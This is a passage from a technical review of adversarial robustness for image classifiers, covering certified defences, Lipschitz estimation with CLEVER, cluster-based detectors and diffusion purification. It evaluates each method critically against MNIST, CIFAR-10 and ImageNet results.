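Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, avoided the list by using a SAT solver, a program that decides whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. When a partial choice leads to a contradiction, the solver records the cause and then skips every combination that shares it.

Their networks suit this method because each weight is −1, 0 or 1 and each hidden neuron outputs 0 or 1. They also round the input. For MNIST, the allowed values are multiples of 0.61, slightly more than twice the budget of 0.3, so an attacker can move a pixel between at most two values. For CIFAR-10, the allowed values are about 16.3/255 apart. The table shows the results for their larger network design.

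| Images | Budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 97.46% | 95.47% | 91.68% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 96.36% | 87.90% | 77.59% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 47.35% | 38.22% | 30.49% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 35.00% | 26.41% | 22.55% |

The solver reached a definite answer for every image, taking less than a hundredth of a second on average, so the last column is the exact robust accuracy. On MNIST at 0.3, PGD overestimated robust accuracy by 10 percentage points.

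The error can be larger when the attack uses a poor stand-in for the steps without a useful gradient. With a cruder stand-in during training and attack, a CIFAR-10 network seemed to keep 22.79% accuracy at 8/255, but its true robust accuracy, computed by the solver, was 11.13%. These networks have such steps in every layer, so rounding the input explains only part of the gap. Even so, the results give reason to doubt that the 97.24% for rounded MNIST digits is close to the true value.

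The highest certified accuracies on MNIST now come from networks that receive unrounded pixels. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) certified 98.53% of test digits at a budget of 0.1 and 93.98% at 0.3. Its training method uses interval bounds, which track the lowest and highest value that each neuron could take. For example, if a tiny network computes 2 − max(0, a + b) and the attacker can set a and b anywhere between −1 and 1, then a + b lies between −2 and 2, max(0, a + b) lies between 0 and 2, and the output lies between 0 and 2. These bounds prove that the output is never negative without testing any inputs.

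At 0.1, rounding's 96.43% beat the best earlier result that Chen and colleagues cited, 94.18%, but it is now about 2 points behind the best. At 0.3, the difference between 4.31% and 93.98% reflects the methods of proof more than the classifiers. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark for certified training, includes an adversarially trained MNIST network that takes unrounded inputs and kept 93.83% accuracy under attack at this budget. The verification software certified none of the first ten images, even with 1,000 seconds for each. Melis and colleagues used the same network design but trained it to be easy to verify.

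### Pixel values in the two datasets

On MNIST, a histogram by Chen and colleagues confirms that very few pixels lie between black and white, where the cutoff falls.

CIFAR-10 has no such gap. Its training images contain 51.2 million pixels in about 4 million distinct colours, about a quarter of all possible 8-bit colours. For a sample of these colours, Chen and colleagues plotted how many training pixels lie within 8/255 of each one. The most crowded neighbourhood in the dataset contains 1,567,080 pixels, about 3% of the total, and many others contain a few hundred or a few thousand. The pixels are densest along the line of greys, where red, green and blue are equal, and the plots show no separate clusters.

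The codebook algorithm picks its codewords along this line of greys. These codewords represent vivid colours poorly, and there are no empty gaps between them for the cutoffs. The evidence that the pixels don't form clusters comes from looking at a plot, but a cutoff that protects every pixel against changes of up to 8/255 would need an empty band 16/255 wide, which should be visible in the plot.

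The lack of clusters in CIFAR-10's pixel colours is consistent with the finding that its images of different classes are well separated. Two images are far apart in ℓ∞ distance if they differ a lot at just one pixel, even if their pixels together cover a continuous range of colours. In the idealized model, separated pixel values guarantee separated images, because two images with different skeletons differ by at least 3Γ/4 at some pixel. The missing clusters are therefore evidence against rounding to a fixed set of colours, but not against the existence of a robust classifier. Colours could still form clusters within a single photograph, which both Zhang and Liang, and Feng and colleagues, tried to use.

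### Counting what the attacker can produce

Chen and colleagues measured how hard a dataset is to defend by counting the codewords that an attacker can reach at each pixel and multiplying these counts across all pixels. The product is the number of different rounded images that the attacker can produce from one original.

For the median MNIST image, about 47 of the 784 pixels can change codeword, which gives 2⁴⁷, or about 140 trillion, possible images. (The paper mistakenly gives 47 as the number of possible images.) Checking them all at a million images a second would take about four and a half years, which is why the certificate ran out of time at large budgets.

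For the median CIFAR-10 image with 300 codewords, the count is about 300²⁷⁶, or roughly 10⁶⁸⁴. This is equivalent to an average of between four and five codeword choices for each of the 1,024 pixels. In the median MNIST image, 94% of the pixels have no alternative, and the rest have only one. An attacker can therefore recolour much of a CIFAR-10 image, but can only make some strokes of an MNIST digit thinner, thicker or more ragged.

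Chen and colleagues use this count to argue that rounding will fail on CIFAR-10. They assume that an ordinary network's input space is full of tiny regions with different labels, so that wrong labels lie close to almost every image. Keeping the classifier accurate requires many codewords, which give the attacker many possible rounded images. They conclude that the attacker can very likely reach one with a wrong label.

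This argument is a plausible heuristic, not a proof. The base model receives only the rounded version of an attacked image, so a tiny region with a wrong label is harmless if no rounded image falls inside it. The argument doesn't show that one does.

The number of possible images is also a poor measure of robustness. Rounding cannot increase this number, since each rounded image comes from at least one allowed change. Without rounding, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can set each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image to one of up to 17 levels, which allows up to about 10³⁷⁸⁰ images. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, even a black pixel can take 77 values, so every digit has at least 10¹⁴⁷⁹ altered versions. Yet Melis and colleagues proved that their network labels all of them correctly for 93.98% of test digits. An attack can succeed only if some reachable image gets a wrong label, and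 that depends on the base model.

Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to base models with poor robustness. The attacks support it for such models, since rounding to 300 colours barely helped an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. The number of possible images predicts little about an adversarially trained network. Rounding left that network's accuracy under attack almost unchanged, so the huge number of images did it no visible harm.

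A one-pixel example in the same paper has a related weakness. The example divides the values from 0 to 1 into m equal intervals that alternate between two classes. With far fewer than m codewords, images of both classes round to the same value, and with about m codewords, small changes can move an image from one codeword to another. Once the budget reaches half the width of an interval, however, the classes are too close together for any classifier to be robust, whereas the collected CIFAR-10 images are well separated at the usual budget.

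Chen and colleagues also state that their arguments extend to defences that replace whole patches of an image, but they neither count the outcomes for patches nor test such a defence. The extension is not obvious. Two patches are far apart in ℓ∞ distance if they differ strongly at any one pixel, so patches may be well separated even where single colours are not. At the extreme, each codeword is a whole training image. The CIFAR-10 codewords of different classes are then well separated, but they represent new images so badly that the nearest one usually has the wrong label. Only measurements on patches could show whether any intermediate size is both separated enough and representative enough. The successful attack on image quilting doesn't prove that every patch-based defence must fail.

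## Certified classifiers built from the shape of the data

Rounding treats every pixel separately and ignores classes. A defence can instead model each whole class as a shape, such as a flat sheet, a box or an ellipsoid, and give an input the label of the shape that fits it best. If the shapes are simple enough, a short calculation shows how far an input lies from the nearest point where the label changes. This distance certifies that no smaller change to the input can alter its label, so the defender doesn't need to list what the attacker can produce.

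### Classes near flat subspaces

Pal and colleagues, who proved that robustness requires localized classes, built such a classifier for classes that lie near linear subspaces (lines, planes and their higher-dimensional counterparts through the origin). An image near a subspace is roughly a weighted sum of training images from the same subspace. The classifier therefore tries to rebuild the input x from training images s₁, …, s_M, with weights c₁, …, c_M and a remainder e that minimize

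Σ|cᵢ| + (λ/2)·‖e‖², where x = Σcᵢsᵢ + e.

The first term favours using few training images, and λ sets the penalty for leaving part of the input unexplained. The classifier predicts the most common label among the selected training images.

The certificate comes from an equivalent geometric problem. The points whose dot product with every training image lies between −1 and 1 form a solid with flat faces, and each face corresponds to one or more training images. The classifier multiplies the input by λ and finds the point of this solid nearest to the result. The face containing that point determines which training images vote. All inputs that lead to the same face get the same votes and therefore the same label. These inputs fill a flat-sided region that can extend infinitely far in some directions.

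Suppose two classes occupy planes that cross at a right angle. In a slice perpendicular to the line where they meet, each plane appears as a line through (0, 0). Take one training image from each class, at (1, 0) for class A and (0, 1) for class B. The solid is a square with both coordinates between −1 and 1. With λ = 2, an input at (0.9, 0.1) is scaled to (1.8, 0.2), and the nearest point of the square is (1, 0.2), on the side that belongs to class A. Every input whose first coordinate is above 0.5 and whose second is between −0.5 and 0.5 ends up on that same side. An attacker can therefore move the input at (0.9, 0.1) by almost 0.4 in any direction, or any distance to the right, without changing its label. But an input near the crossing, such as (0.3, 0.2), stays inside the square after scaling, so no training image determines its label. A larger λ shrinks this undecided zone but narrows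 the certified strip.

Pal and colleagues compared their classifier on MNIST with randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ and the top label has probability p above 1/2, no change to the image with ℓ2 length below σ·Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the label.

They scaled every image to an ℓ2 length of 1 and attacked the smoothed classifier using only changes that the subspace classifier was certified to withstand. With changes of length about 0.4, the smoothed classifier's accuracy fell below 10%, while the subspace classifier kept its clean accuracy of about 97%. The smoothed classifier's certified accuracy dropped below 10% at a change length of 0.06.

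This test favours the subspace classifier because it allows only attacks that cannot fool that classifier. When Pal and colleagues removed the restriction, an attack that uses only predicted labels did fool it. The smoothing certificate was also weaker than it had to be, because it relied on only 100 noisy copies of each image. Even if all 100 get the same label, p could be as low as 0.933 at the required confidence of 99.9%, which limits the radius to 1.5σ. Using 100,000 copies would allow a radius of up to 3.8σ. The experiment still shows that each method can certify changes that the other can't.

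For CIFAR-10, they applied the method to features that a neural network had extracted from the photographs. The certificate covers changes to the features, but a small change to the pixels may cause a large change in the features. A certificate for changes to the pixels also needs a limit on how much the network can magnify a change.

### Boxes against attacks on a few pixels

*Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (Pal, Vidal and Sulam, 2024) considers an attacker who can change only a few pixels, but by any amount, so rounding does not help.

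Their classifier is a set of labelled boxes. Each box sets a lowest and a highest value for every pixel, and the distance from an image to a box is the number of pixels outside these limits. The classifier gives an image the label of the nearest box. Changing one pixel alters each distance by at most 1, so the label stays the same if the number of changed pixels is less than half the gap between the distance to the nearest box and the distance to the nearest box with a different label. Suppose an image has 3 pixels outside the nearest box, labelled "7", and 30 outside the nearest box with any other label. If an attacker changes 13 pixels, the image is at most 16 from the first box and at least 17 from any box with a different label, so the classifier still labels it "7".

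Training starts with boxes that extend 0.1 in each direction from randomly chosen training images, then adjusts the boxes' limits by gradient descent. The number of pixels outside their limits has no useful gradient, so training instead uses how far each pixel lies outside its limits. The certificate uses the exact count, so this approximation doesn't weaken it.

The classifier certified at least half of the MNIST test images against changes to 13 pixels, or 1.7% of the image. Earlier methods, which classify many copies of an image, each with some pixels blanked out, and take a vote, reached 8 to 12 pixels at their best settings. On Fashion-MNIST, the classifier reached 22 pixels, and the one earlier method tested reached 16. Some earlier methods certified more images when the attacker could change only a few pixels, so the classifier gives up some accuracy on clean and lightly attacked images.

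Pal and colleagues also proved that robustness to changes of k pixels requires at least one class to be localized, meaning that it fits in a volume of C·exp(−k²/n), where n is the number of pixels and C is at least 1. This condition is very weak at realistic values of k. For k = 13 and n = 784, the exponential is 0.81, so the class could still fill most of the pixel cube. The certificate depends on how many pixels separate the boxes, not on the boxes' volume.

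They found the boxes harder to train on more complex datasets and report no results for photographs. The box shape may be part of the problem, because a box that holds many different photographs of cats has to allow almost any value at each pixel, and would then hold many photographs of dogs too.

### Principal components that use few pixels

A linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum of the pixels with a cutoff, has the simplest certificate. Its certified ℓ∞ radius is the distance between the weighted sum and the cutoff (the margin), divided by the total of the absolute values of the weights. For ℓ2 changes, the divisor is the ℓ2 norm of the weights.

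*Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, Druilhe and Saue, 2025) uses this to argue for sparse principal components, which capture the main variation in the images using only a small share of the pixels each. With a margin of 0.4, four weights of 0.5 give an ℓ∞ radius of 0.2, while a single weight of 1 gives 0.4. The ℓ2 radius is 0.4 in both cases, so concentrating the weights helps only against ℓ∞ changes.

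This argument does not guarantee an advantage for the classifiers tested in the paper. On MNIST, each sparse component kept about 5% of its weights, or about 39 pixels, but the classifiers used 100 to 200 components, enough to cover every pixel many times over. The argument for ℓ2 changes has a further problem, because projecting an image onto sparse components can lengthen a change. Projecting onto ordinary principal components never does, since they have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. The paper's sparse components also have length 1 but need not be perpendicular.

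Sparse components did prove more robust in the experiments. Steunou and colleagues placed a small network with two hidden layers after the projection and attacked the whole classifier. On MNIST, under the fast gradient sign method at 0.1, accuracy stayed above 95% with sparse components and fell below 80% with ordinary ones. At 0.2, it was about 70% with sparse components and close to chance with ordinary ones. Results were similar under PGD and on a greyscale CIFAR-10 task with only aeroplanes and frogs, although the advantage under Square Attack was slight. All of this evidence comes from attacks, because the exact certificates cover only linear classifiers and the paper reports no certified accuracy.

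### One cluster of features per class

*Adversarial robustness for latent models* (Javanmard and Mehrabi, 2022) gives a theoretical reason to look for clusters in a space with fewer dimensions than the image. In one of its models, two classes follow normal distributions over a few hidden variables, and a fixed map turns these variables into an image. If the map stretches every hidden direction by a large enough factor, an ℓ2 change to the image changes the hidden variables only slightly. The classifier with the best clean accuracy then also becomes the best under attack as the dimension grows. By contrast, the smooth generators of Fawzi and colleagues stretch so little that a small change to the image can cross between classes.

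Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, try to create such clusters for real photographs:

1. A pretrained network called FARE-4, the encoder, turns each image into a list of features. Its weights stay fixed.
2. A few extra layers reduce the features to 128 numbers. Their training pushes different classes into perpendicular directions and makes each class spread about equally in all directions. For ImageNet, a further penalty pushes each class towards a normal distribution.
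3. For each class k, the method calculates the average μₖ, the share of images πₖ and the covariance matrix Σₖ, which describes how far the cluster extends in each direction.
4. A new image with features z gets the label of the class with the highest score:

−(z − μₖ)ᵀ Σₖ⁻¹ (z − μₖ) − ln det Σₖ + 2 ln πₖ.

The first term is the squared distance to the cluster's centre, measured relative to its spread in each direction. Points at the same distance form an ellipsoid, so the method is called a nearest-ellipsoid classifier. The other two terms adjust for the size of the cluster and how common the class is. Statisticians call this rule quadratic discriminant analysis. It has the lowest possible clean error if the clusters are exactly normal.

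Let m be the lead of the best score over the second best. The label can't change if the features move by less than

r = m / (c + √(c² + λm)).

Here 2c is the fastest initial rate at which the lead over any other class can shrink, and λ allows for any increase in that rate as the input moves. If all clusters have the same shape, λ is 0 and r = m/(2c). Suppose two equally common clusters have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and centres 6 apart. For an input 1 from its own centre, on the line to the other, the lead is m = 5² − 1² = 24. Since c = 6, r = 2, which is exactly the distance from the input to the midpoint between the centres.

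The last step converts this into a radius for images. If the encoder and the extra layers have a Lipschitz constant of L near the image, the image radius is r/L. In the example, L = 2 gives a radius of 1.

This rule can certify far more than the general theorem on strongly localized classes. Suppose two round clusters in 128 dimensions have a standard deviation of 1 and centres 8 apart. With a budget of 1, a cut halfway between them has a robust error of only 0.13%. If the theorem is applied with balls as the sets, each ball needs a radius of about 13 to hold 99% of its class. When enlarged by twice the budget, it also contains about nine tenths of the other class, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing. Emmanouilidis and colleagues found the same advantage in simulations with normally distributed classes, where their certified accuracy came close to the accuracy under PGD.

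The next table shows their certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at three ℓ2 budgets. The other rows come from methods based on randomized smoothing.

| Method | Clean | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing with adversarial training (2019) | 86.2% | 81.0% | 54.4% | 34.8% |
| Ensemble trained with noise (2022) | 81.4% | 70.4% | 57.8% | 34.4% |
| Ensemble with adversarial training (2022) | 72.6% | 67.0% | 60.2% | 39.5% |
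| Nearest ellipsoid (2026) | 90.14% | 84.5% | 78.2% | 40.5% |

The nearest-ellipsoid classifier leads at every budget, by 18 points at 0.5 but only 1 point at 1.0. It does not have the highest score on ImageNet, where the comparison includes methods that remove noise with a diffusion model.

| Method | 1.0 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| DensePure, with a diffusion model (2022) | 67.0% | 42.2% |
| Another method with a diffusion model (2023) | 54.3% | 29.5% |
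| Smoothing with adversarial training (2020) | 45.0% | 28.0% |
| Ensemble (2022) | 44.4% | 30.4% |
| Nearest ellipsoid (2026) | 45.7% | 31.1% |

The ellipsoid method's main advantage over DensePure is that it takes 2.7 minutes per image instead of 36.5. Ordinary randomized smoothing is only slightly slower, at 3.0 minutes. The competing results date from 2019 to 2023, and the CIFAR-10 comparison leaves out the diffusion methods that did best on ImageNet, so it doesn't show that the ellipsoids are the best certified method on CIFAR-10.

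### An estimated radius is not a proved one

The formula for r is exact, but the image radius is only as reliable as the value of L. If the true L in the example were 4 instead of 2, the radius would be 0.5, and a certificate for changes of up to 1.0 would be false. Finding L exactly is impractical for a large network. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan, 2020) cites a proof that calculating it exactly is NP-hard for ℓ2 changes, and proves that even approximating Lipschitz constants is hard.

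Emmanouilidis and colleagues instead estimate L with CLEVER. According to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), CLEVER samples points around an image, measures the size of the gradient at each, and fits an extreme value distribution to the results. It takes the upper end of that distribution as the largest gradient in the neighbourhood. If the estimate is too low, the radius will be too large.

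Goodfellow (2018) objected in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." His counterexample rounds each pixel to one of about 255 levels before passing the image to an undefended network. The rounding makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, so CLEVER treats the network as constant and rates it as extremely robust, although rounding this finely barely changes the network's behavior.

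CLEVER applies only to functions with a finite Lipschitz constant. A staircase function doesn't have one, so Goodfellow replaced the jumps with steep ramps. If the ramps cover 0.01% of a single pixel's range, 1,000 random samples miss all of them 90% of the time. He also pointed out that CLEVER gives no warning when it fails. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) accepts his argument and calls this a soundness problem.

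Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that a designer who knows about the rounding can use BPDA to approximate the gradients it hides. They tested this on an ImageNet network with colours stored in 3 bits. The average ℓ2 score for the second most likely label fell from 0.142 to 0.102, so rounding no longer made the network look more robust. This answers the staircase example, but not the objection that a sample can miss the steepest point. Weng and colleagues still describe the score as an estimated lower bound.

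In practice the error may be small. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) compares CLEVER with a method whose bounds are guaranteed. CLEVER's estimates of the Lipschitz constant were almost always too low, by about 1% on average. There were also outliers. For a network with 3,000 neurons, CLEVER gave 127 at one stage of training and less than 4 at every other stage, and the guaranteed method confirmed that the 127 was wrong. An overestimate only makes the radius too small, but this one shows that a single estimate can be far off. FARE-4 is much larger than the networks tested and has many more inputs, so the 1% figure may not carry over.

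The score also depends on the size of the sampled neighbourhood. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which describes a software library that includes CLEVER, caps the score at the neighbourhood's radius because the estimate might not hold outside it. The samples must therefore extend at least 1.0 from the image to support a claim about changes of that length. Emmanouilidis and colleagues do not report the radius or the number of samples.

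Their formula for the image radius also contains an error. The printed theorem multiplies only the square root in the denominator by L, when it should multiply the whole denominator. In the example with L = 2, this gives a radius of 24/(2·6 + 6) = 1.33 instead of 1, and for large L the overstatement approaches a factor of two. The proof in the appendix multiplies the whole denominator by L but includes an incorrect extra factor. The description of the experiments doesn't make clear which version produced the results.

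The table's certified accuracies for the ellipsoids are therefore estimates. Randomized smoothing also relies on sampling, but the probability that its certificate is wrong has a known upper bound. An attack could expose a bad estimate by finding an adversarial perturbation smaller than the stated radius. Emmanouilidis and colleagues ran PGD on their simulated data but report no attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

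An encoder whose Lipschitz constant is known from its design would remove the problem but lose some accuracy. The best network of this kind that Prach and Lampert cite certified 78.1% of CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 0.14, a smaller share than the estimate for the ellipsoids at 0.25.

### How much the clusters contribute

The encoder, FARE-4, was already robust before an ellipsoid was fitted to its features. It comes from work on adversarial fine-tuning, which continues training a pretrained network on attacked images. In this case, the aim was to make the network's features change little under attack. The fine-tuning should lower L, and a lower L raises the certified radius of any classifier built on the features.

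Two comparisons would separate the effects. One would fit ellipsoids to the features of an ordinary encoder, and the other would use the same estimate of L to certify a plain linear classifier on FARE-4. Emmanouilidis and colleagues report neither, so the source of the high accuracy remains unclear. The extra layers probably help by moving the classes apart, but layers that do this can also enlarge the attacker's changes.

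The clusters are also only approximately normal. Emmanouilidis and colleagues prove that if the real features have a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most D from the fitted clusters, certified accuracy is at most √(D/2) lower on the real features than on perfect clusters. The bound allows a loss of 10 percentage points when D is 0.02 and becomes uninformative when D reaches 2, because it then allows a loss of 100 points.

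The paper reports no value of D. It instead tests each class for normality, checking for asymmetry and unusually heavy or light tails, and reports that every class passes on both datasets. Passing this test doesn't put a limit on D. The average test scores, 0.027 for CIFAR-10 and 0.014 for ImageNet, are also hard to interpret because the paper doesn't say what they measure. If they are p-values, both are below the usual threshold of 0.05 and would count against normality.

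The proof of the bound also has a gap. It compares the distributions of the features without their labels, so it bounds the drop in the share of predictions that are certified, whether or not they are correct. If two classes swapped labels, D would stay the same, but the classifier would misclassify almost every image in both.

The certified accuracy measured on test images needs no correction for imperfect clusters, because it already uses the real features. The formula for r describes the fitted classifier and holds for any input, even if the clusters are far from normal. Poorly fitting ellipsoids would cause wrong labels or small margins, which would lower the measured certified accuracy. The reported figures still depend on the estimate of L.

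## Learned clusters and generative models under adaptive attack

A certificate requires class shapes simple enough to measure and a bound on how strongly the network reacts to changes in the image. Many defences use learned structure without providing either. Some train a network so that each class forms a tight cluster in its internal features. Others use purification, in which a generative model moves an attacked image back towards typical images. The evidence for these defences is that attacks on them failed, so the strength of that evidence depends on how strong the attacks were.

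### Classes pulled apart inside the network

The last hidden layer of a classifier turns an image into a list of numbers, its features. Even after ordinary training, the features of images in the same class cluster together. In *MadNet*, Rozenberg, Elidan and El-Yaniv (2019) found that in an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, trucks lay closest to automobiles and dogs closest to cats. When an attack could aim for any wrong label, the network often misclassified trucks as automobiles and dogs as cats.

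Wider gaps between the clusters might therefore make attacks harder. MadNet adds three terms to the usual classification loss:

- The first term compares the features of two images. It favours the same direction for images of one class and perpendicular directions for images of different classes.
- The second penalizes the spread of each class around its average.
- The third penalizes the size of the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how fast each feature changes with each pixel value.

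The Jacobian matters because the distance between clusters doesn't determine robustness by itself. If η is the smallest feature distance between images of different classes and ‖J‖ is the size of the Jacobian, an attacker needs to change the image by a length of roughly η/‖J‖ or more. If η is 10 and ‖J‖ is 100, that length is 0.1. Multiplying every feature by two doubles η to 20 but also doubles ‖J‖ to 200, so the length is still 0.1. Separated features help only if a small change to the image can't move its features from one cluster to another. The certified nearest-ellipsoid classifier accounts for this by dividing a radius in feature space by a Lipschitz constant.

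Rozenberg and colleagues present η/‖J‖ as an approximation, not a guarantee. It uses the Jacobian at the original image, but the features may change faster at nearby images. It also assumes that the attacker has to move the features all the way to another class, but the predicted label changes once they cross the boundary between the two clusters.

MadNet was tested on 1,000 images that it had labelled correctly before the attack. Under ten steps of PGD with a budget of 0.02, about 5/255, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network got every image wrong. MadNet got 55.2% right, or 60.2% when combined with adversarial training. If the images that each version of MadNet mislabels without an attack also count as errors, these figures fall to about 52% and 55%.

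An attack of only ten steps is a weak test. An almost identical attack, which only lacks PGD's random starting point, lowered the adversarially trained version's score from 60.2% to 54.8%. The starting point should have made little difference if the attacks had run long enough.

A result from the Carlini–Wagner attack is a clearer warning. The attack balances the size of the change to an image against its effect on the prediction, without a fixed budget. Rozenberg and colleagues normally added an ℓ∞ limit. When they removed it, the adversarially trained network still labelled 61.5% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly, although an attack without a limit should succeed on all of them. This may be because they fixed the balance in advance instead of searching for the best value for each image. If so, the 61.5% reflects the attack's settings rather than the network's robustness.

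One check favours MadNet. Adversarial examples made for a copy of the network did much less harm than white-box attacks, leaving 95.7% accuracy under PGD, as expected if the gradients were useful to an attacker.

Related losses that lack a sensitivity term did badly under later attacks. The main rival in the MadNet experiments, a defence by Mustafa and colleagues, confines each class to its own region of feature space. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is below 1% on the RobustBench leaderboard. Pang and colleagues proposed the Max-Mahalanobis centre loss, which fixes one centre per class in advance, with the centres as far apart as possible, and pulls each image's features towards the centre of its class. Tramèr and colleagues broke this defence and twelve others. Without adversarial training, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to almost zero.

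### Checking where an image lands

A defence can also use clusters to check the model's prediction. A nearest-neighbour check finds the training images whose features are closest to the new image's. It accepts the prediction if most of them have the predicted label, and otherwise flags the image as suspicious. One distance-based detector estimates the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) of the features from the distances to their nearest neighbours. Another uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image lies from a class centre relative to the spread of the class.

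All these checks assume that an attacked image lies where genuine images rarely do. Joe, Hamm and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption in *Learning to Separate Clusters of Adversarial Representations for Robust Adversarial Detection*, using an MNIST network whose features clustered around one centre per class. Their attack pushed each image's features towards the centre of a chosen wrong class. The resulting features overlapped with those of genuine images of that class, so no distance threshold could separate the two groups.

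They then trained a network to send adversarial examples to a cluster of their own:

1. Attack the current network, trying to bring each training image close to the centre of a wrong class.
2. If the attack succeeds, label the result as a member of an extra, adversarial class.
3. If it fails, keep the original label.
4. Train the network to move every image, altered or not, towards the centre for its label.

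At test time, the classifier chooses the nearest class centre and rejects the image if even that centre is too far away. The cutoffs reject 1% of unaltered images.

The table shows how often an adaptive attack caused an undetected error on CIFAR-10, counting only images that the system had accepted and labelled correctly before the attack. Targeted attacks try to produce a particular wrong label, rather than any wrong label as in untargeted attacks. The attacks used 1,000 steps and the most harmful step size found. The two adversarially trained networks acted as detectors by rejecting low-confidence predictions.

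| Defence | Clean accuracy | Targeted, 0.03 | Untargeted, 0.03 | Untargeted, 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate adversarial cluster | 84% | 19% | 40% | 61% |
| The same without the extra cluster | 87% | 28% | 55% | 89% |
| Adversarial training | 87% | 15% | 44% | 80% |
| TRADES | 83% | 11% | 40% | 82% |
| LID | 83% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 93% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Feature squeezing | 87% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

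The checks added to networks without robust training failed almost completely. Feature squeezing had caught 85% of successful CIFAR-10 attacks when attackers were unaware of it, but a version that smooths the image stopped none of the attacks here.

The separate cluster helps, since removing it raises the success rate of untargeted attacks from 40% to 55% at a budget of 0.03. But at that budget the detector does no better than TRADES. The detector is also trained on attacked images, many with their original labels, so much of its robustness probably comes from that training. Its advantage over TRADES becomes clear at 0.06, twice the budget used in training.

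The comparison also depends on the cutoff. Joe and colleagues report a second measure, roughly the probability that a detector gives a higher suspicion score to a random adversarial example than to a random clean image. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. For untargeted attacks at 0.03, the value is 0.69 for their detector and 0.91 for TRADES.

### Clusters in networks that are already robust

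Bai, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models*, found a form of clustering in adversarially trained networks, as one might expect if clustering made networks robust. They removed the non-linear parts of a trained network, such as its activation functions, which left one list of pixel weights for each class. In adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, the weights for the four vehicle classes were strongly correlated with each other, as were those for the six animal classes. Correlations between vehicles and animals were close to −1. Ordinary networks showed this pattern much less clearly.

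The features of the complete networks followed the same pattern, with the average features of cats closer to those of dogs than to those of trucks. Attacks on a robust network could often turn one animal into another, but almost never a vehicle into an animal. These clusters are therefore groups of related classes. They don't support a loss like MadNet's, which makes every pair of classes perpendicular, including cats and dogs.

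Bai and colleagues tested whether clustering contributes to robustness by adding to adversarial training a penalty that pulls together the outputs for each group of classes.

| CIFAR-10 test at 8/255 | Adversarial training | With clustering penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, best checkpoint | 84.20% | 85.43% |
| PGD with 20 steps, best checkpoint | 50.12% | 52.54% |
| AutoAttack, best checkpoint | 46.58% | 47.21% |
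| AutoAttack, end of training | 41.90% | 43.21% |

They interpret the gains as evidence that clustering improves robustness. But the gain for the best checkpoint shrinks from 2.4 points under PGD to 0.6 under the stronger AutoAttack, and any penalty that reduces overfitting might have a similar effect. Clustering could also be a by-product of robust training. If a network can't rely on fine detail, it has to use larger features such as shape and background, which related classes share. Adding the penalty to ordinary training and attacking the resulting network would test more directly whether clustering causes robustness.

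### Moving an image back towards the data

Purification leaves the classifier alone and cleans the image first. Current purifiers mostly use diffusion models. The defence first adds noise to an input x:

x_t = √a · x + √(1 − a) · z.

Here z is standard normal noise, and a falls from 1 towards 0 as the amount of noise grows. The diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps, and the classifier labels the result.

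Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, give a formula that explains why this moves an image towards the data. For noise with standard deviation σ, an ideal denoiser returns

D(x) = x + σ² · ∇ log p(x),

where p is the probability density of noisy images. The gradient, known as the score, points towards images that are more probable.

For the one-pixel images with values near 0.6 and 1, suppose both values are equally common and σ is 0.1. The denoiser then moves a pixel at 0.7 to 0.607. It works like a soft version of rounding that uses the learned distribution instead of a list of codewords. Like rounding, it is sensitive to small changes between clusters, and at 0.8, halfway between them, it magnifies a small change fourfold.

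Diffusion purifiers don't search for the nearest image that the model can produce, so the guarantee that Fawzi and colleagues proved for such a search does not cover them.

Purification needs enough noise to remove the attack, but not so much that the classifier mislabels the image. In *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the classifier labelled one picture of a dog "frog" after 100 noising steps, but labelled it correctly after 60. For another image, 100 steps were too few to remove the attack. Sun and colleagues therefore choose the amount of noise separately for each image, adding more when the length of the score is large, because this length tends to grow with the size of the attacker's change.

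The overall pattern of an attack remains easy to distinguish from the added noise, even when the noise is much larger than the attack at any one pixel. Suppose a is 0.9 and pixel values run from −1 to 1, as is usual for diffusion models. The noise then has a standard deviation of 0.32, about five times the size of an attacker's change of 8/255 on the usual scale, which becomes about 0.06. But if the attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by this amount, the whole change has a length of 3.3, while the noise in that direction has a standard deviation of only 0.32. The defence therefore depends on the denoiser not reproducing the attack's pattern.

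More noise would hide the attack better. Nguyen and colleagues cite a theorem showing that the distributions of clean and attacked images become more alike as noise increases. But the theorem does not guarantee that the purified image belongs to the original class, because the noise erases the original image along with the attack.

### Why purifiers are hard to test

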